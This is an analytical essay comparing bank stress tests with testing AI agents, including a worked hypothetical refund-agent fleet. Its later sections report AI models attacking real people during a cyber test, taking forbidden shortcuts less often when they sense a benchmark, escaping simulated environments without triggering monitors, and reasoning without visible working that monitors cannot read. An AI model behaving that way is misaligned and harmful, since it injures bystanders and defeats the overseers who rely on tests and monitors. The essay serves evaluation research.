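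AI testers have a big advantage over bank supervisors because they can break a premise in a copy of the system and observe the result. A supervisor can't cause a recession, so it needs a model to turn the scenario into losses, and an outdated model was a large part of why the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed. Ten premises make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so there are 175 cases to test, counting each premise alone. No bank will ever have data on that many kinds of recession. Running each case 500 times takes 87,500 runs, which is expensive for a complicated agent but possible.

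However, the run shows only what the agent does. The harm that follows depends on how customers, other companies and other agents respond, which the tester still has to simulate or guess.

A test that runs the real system can also cause harm, unlike a bank test, which happens on paper. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents internet access in a cyber test to match the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, and by October 1 it could resume most of them.

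### Counting harm without a loss record

Banks can add an unpaid credit card bill to a trading loss because both are measured in money. An AI agent's failures might include a wrong refund, a leaked medical record and a security hole in a company's software, and there is no agreed way to convert one into another. A narrow job often has a usable unit, such as money wrongly refunded or minutes of blocked road, but a general model used for thousands of purposes does not, so its developer can't add up its failures into one total.

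Rare harms are a further problem because testers usually observe none. If an agent completes n independent test runs without a serious failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 serious failures a day for a fleet of agents that does a million tasks a day.

Even when rare harms occur, their average frequency can mislead. Dividing the seven runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems by the 481 million records Anthropic searched gives a rate of about one in 69 million. But in recreations of the worst incident's conditions, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. The average rate is so low mostly because models seldom met those conditions, which could change quickly if companies give more agents internet access.

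Basel asks banks for at least five years of data, but AI developers often replace a model within a year. An average over five versions of a model may describe none of them. The conditions an agent works in last longer than the model, though, so a company could estimate the two separately. It would take the frequency of each condition from its own logs and the failure rate under that condition from tests of the current model:

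average failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of days × failure rate)

Suppose an agent fails 1% of tasks on ordinary days and 20% on the one day in fifty when the order database is down. Its average failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. A condition that has never occurred gets zero weight in this average, as it does in the European adjustment for missing bad years.

AI evaluators can therefore estimate a long-run average for common failures. They lack both the unit and the decades of cases that banks have for rare and severe failures, and using the banks' formulas does not provide either.

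### Buffers that need someone to act

Bank capital covers a loss whatever caused it. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a hard limit on what it can do. If each agent can refund at most $50 per conversation and the fleet handles 1,000 conversations an hour, the fleet can't give away more than $50,000 an hour, even if nobody imagined the failure. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because an agent that misreads its instructions can also misread a limit written into them.

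Rollback and human fallback are less like capital because neither helps until someone notices the problem. Restoring an earlier version of the software also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email. Human fallback is limited by how many cases staff can handle an hour, as Waymo found.

The Bank of England's cyber and operational stress test fits these buffers better than the capital test does. As Hall described it to the Treasury Committee, the test assumes that an important service has gone down and examines how a firm recovers. He said a firm should be able to answer what it switches to, whether that back-up is ready, and whether it can handle the volume. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, told the same hearing that a zero-error approach is impossible and that firms should aim to keep disruption within set tolerances. A company that runs AI agents could copy this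 test almost unchanged, without needing a model of losses.

### The tester and the penalty

Microsoft asked experts from eight fields what AI testing could learn from them. Its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity, as fields where a test may produce useful information about risk rather than mainly trigger enforcement. That describes the European Central Bank's reverse tests well, but not the Fed's annual test, whose results normally help set a bank's capital requirement through a formula. Judge's case study for the project, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, is closer to American practice, in which a weak bank usually has to forgo dividends and share buybacks.

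That penalty increases in small steps as a bank's result worsens. The decision to release an AI model is often all or nothing, and a tester whose only penalty is drastic will hesitate to use it. Restricting an agent's permissions could provide smaller penalties. For example, an agent with a mediocre result might still look up orders but lose the power to issue refunds above $20.

If Judge is right that public money made supervisors willing to report bad news in 2009, AI testers need an equivalent. The most plausible equivalent is a replacement that users can switch to, such as an older model, a second supplier or trained staff.

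That will be harder where many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Hall told the Treasury Committee that the top three providers accounted for about 45% of the AI models in the Bank's survey of financial firms, a share that had almost doubled. A regulator that announced a serious flaw in one of those models could cause the disruption it wanted to prevent. British law lets the Treasury bring such suppliers under direct oversight as "critical third parties", but Breeden wrote in April that the Treasury had not yet named any.

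The bank record suggests that independence and secrecy help a tester but are not enough. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate securities that the agencies had helped to design, and the ratings were far too generous. AI auditors who depend on developers' fees and share their tests in advance could be too generous in the same way. Central banks were more independent of the firms they tested, and the Fed kept its models secret for years. Secrecy made the Fed's tests harder to game, but some banks still bought hedges tailored to its scenario.

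AI testers also depend more on the firms they test than bank supervisors do. Supervisors can require a bank to hand over data on its loans, while outside evaluators often see only what a developer chooses to show them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and check specific safety claims, such as the claim that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents internally. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced. Access alone doesn't guarantee effective oversight, since bank examiners have long worked inside the largest American banks, including some that failed.

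### When the system recognizes the test

An AI model might behave better because it is being tested, which a bank's loans can't do. The bank knows that a stress test is coming, but its borrowers don't. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's pre-release tests of new models. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

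A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

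Two experiments did measure a direction, and their results conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

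Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, improving its results when the stated purpose was correct and harming them when it was false. This may partly explain peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at a purpose. The two studies also used different models.

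The possible error is large. Suppose a model takes the shortcut in 7% of the runs it classifies as tests and 34% of the runs it doesn't, and that it classifies 96% of test runs but only 5% of real runs as tests. The measured rate would be about 8%, while the rate in real use would be about 33%. If the effect ran the other way, as Hsu and Arnesen found, the test would overstate the danger instead. A bank can add a margin to an estimate it suspects is too low, but a tester who doesn't know the direction of the error can't tell whether a margin would help.

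Testers also cannot rely on a model to write down any suspicion that it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. A model that can reason this much without writing could also conclude that it is in a test without writing that down.

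The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a simulated one, is at least as worrying. During AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the incident and found that the model often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real.

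Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this. Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, could help settle such disputes. This comparison is the AI version of a backtest, and for common decisions it takes weeks rather than a full economic cycle. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between test results and real use.

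### A test for a fleet of customer-service agents

A hypothetical online store uses AI agents that handle 1,000 conversations an hour and can issue refunds. A conversation fails if the agent does something the store later has to correct, which on ordinary days happens 2% of the time. The store starts by listing the premises its agents rely on:

- The help pages show the current refund policy.
- The order database is up to date.
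- The customer is the person who placed the order.
- The supplier has not changed the model since the last test.
- A member of staff is free when an agent asks for help.

It then builds a copy of its systems, fills it with customers simulated from real transcripts, and breaks some of the premises. The results here are invented:

| Premises broken | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2% |
| Help pages show last month's policy | 6% |
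| Order database is a day behind | 5% |
| Both | 18% |

If the two effects added up, breaking both premises would give a rate of 9%. The actual rate is twice that because the agents usually notice an outdated help page by checking how the store handled recent orders, and now those orders are missing too. Testing each premise separately would not have revealed this.

The first row also helps check whether the agents recognize the test. If they fail in 0.5% of conversations in the copy but 2% in real use, either the simulated customers are too easy or the agents behave differently in the copy.

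Next, the store measures how long it takes to notice a problem. Reviewers read 50 random conversations an hour and raise an alarm if at least five have failed. Under normal conditions, this produces a false alarm about every 13 days. At a failure rate of 18%, the alarm goes off within the first hour 96% of the time, after roughly 160 more failures than usual. If the rate rises only to 8%, the alarm takes 2.7 hours on average, by which time there have again been about 160 extra failures. A moderate problem can do as much damage as a severe one because it takes longer to spot.

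These figures depend on reviewers recognizing every failure. If they check refunds against the same outdated help page, they will approve the agents' mistakes, and the store will learn of them only when customers complain. An AI monitor could read every conversation but might miss the same mistakes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without an alarm, according to 凤凰网, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions, and the model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs.

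The last measurement is recovery. After the alarm, the store stops the agents from issuing refunds, and staff handle all 400 refund conversations an hour. If each person can handle six an hour, the store needs 67 people. With only 40, it falls behind by 160 conversations an hour. If the repair takes eight hours, 1,280 customers are waiting when it ends, and the same staff need more than five hours to clear the backlog after the agents resume. The staff also look up orders in the database that is a day behind, so the store should test them under the same conditions as the agents.

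### How large the fallback should be

The test covers one combination of broken premises that somebody thought of. For a rough idea of how bad an unlisted problem could be, the store can borrow the formula behind Basel capital, which converts an average failure rate into the rate for a very bad period. Here a period is one day, and ρ is the correlation that conversations share because they depend on the same model, data and help pages. With an average of 2%, the failure rate at the 99.9% level is

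Φ[(−2.054 + √ρ × 3.090) / √(1−ρ)]

| Correlation ρ | Failure rate at the 99.9% level | Failed conversations an hour | Staff needed to redo them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 20 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 81 | 14 |
| 0.15 | 18% | 176 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 33% | 333 | 56 |

The failure rate would exceed these levels on one day in a thousand, or about once in three years. The staff numbers assume that someone can identify the failed conversations. If nobody can, people have to take over every refund, and the store again needs 67 of them.

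Nobody yet knows the correlation for AI agents. Basel uses 0.15 for mortgages, but thousands of copies of one model reading the same help page may be much more alike than thousands of homeowners. Different models tend to choose the same wrong answer on test questions, which is a reason to expect some correlation even between models from different suppliers, but this tendency can't be converted into a value of ρ.

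A store could estimate the correlation ρ from how much its failure rate varies from day to day. Under the formula's model, a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points would imply a correlation of 0.05, and 2.2 points would imply 0.15. But that estimate would come from ordinary days, and the correlation could be much higher on a day when a shared premise fails.

The 2% may be wrong for the same reason. The formula requires an average over all days, including bad ones, but the store measured its rate on ordinary days. If the correlation is 0.30 and 2% is the failure rate on the median day, the true average is about 4.3% and the rate at the 99.9% level is about 49%. The store would need 82 people on standby to redo that many conversations. Few stores would pay for that, so a low limit on automatic refunds is probably the better buffer.
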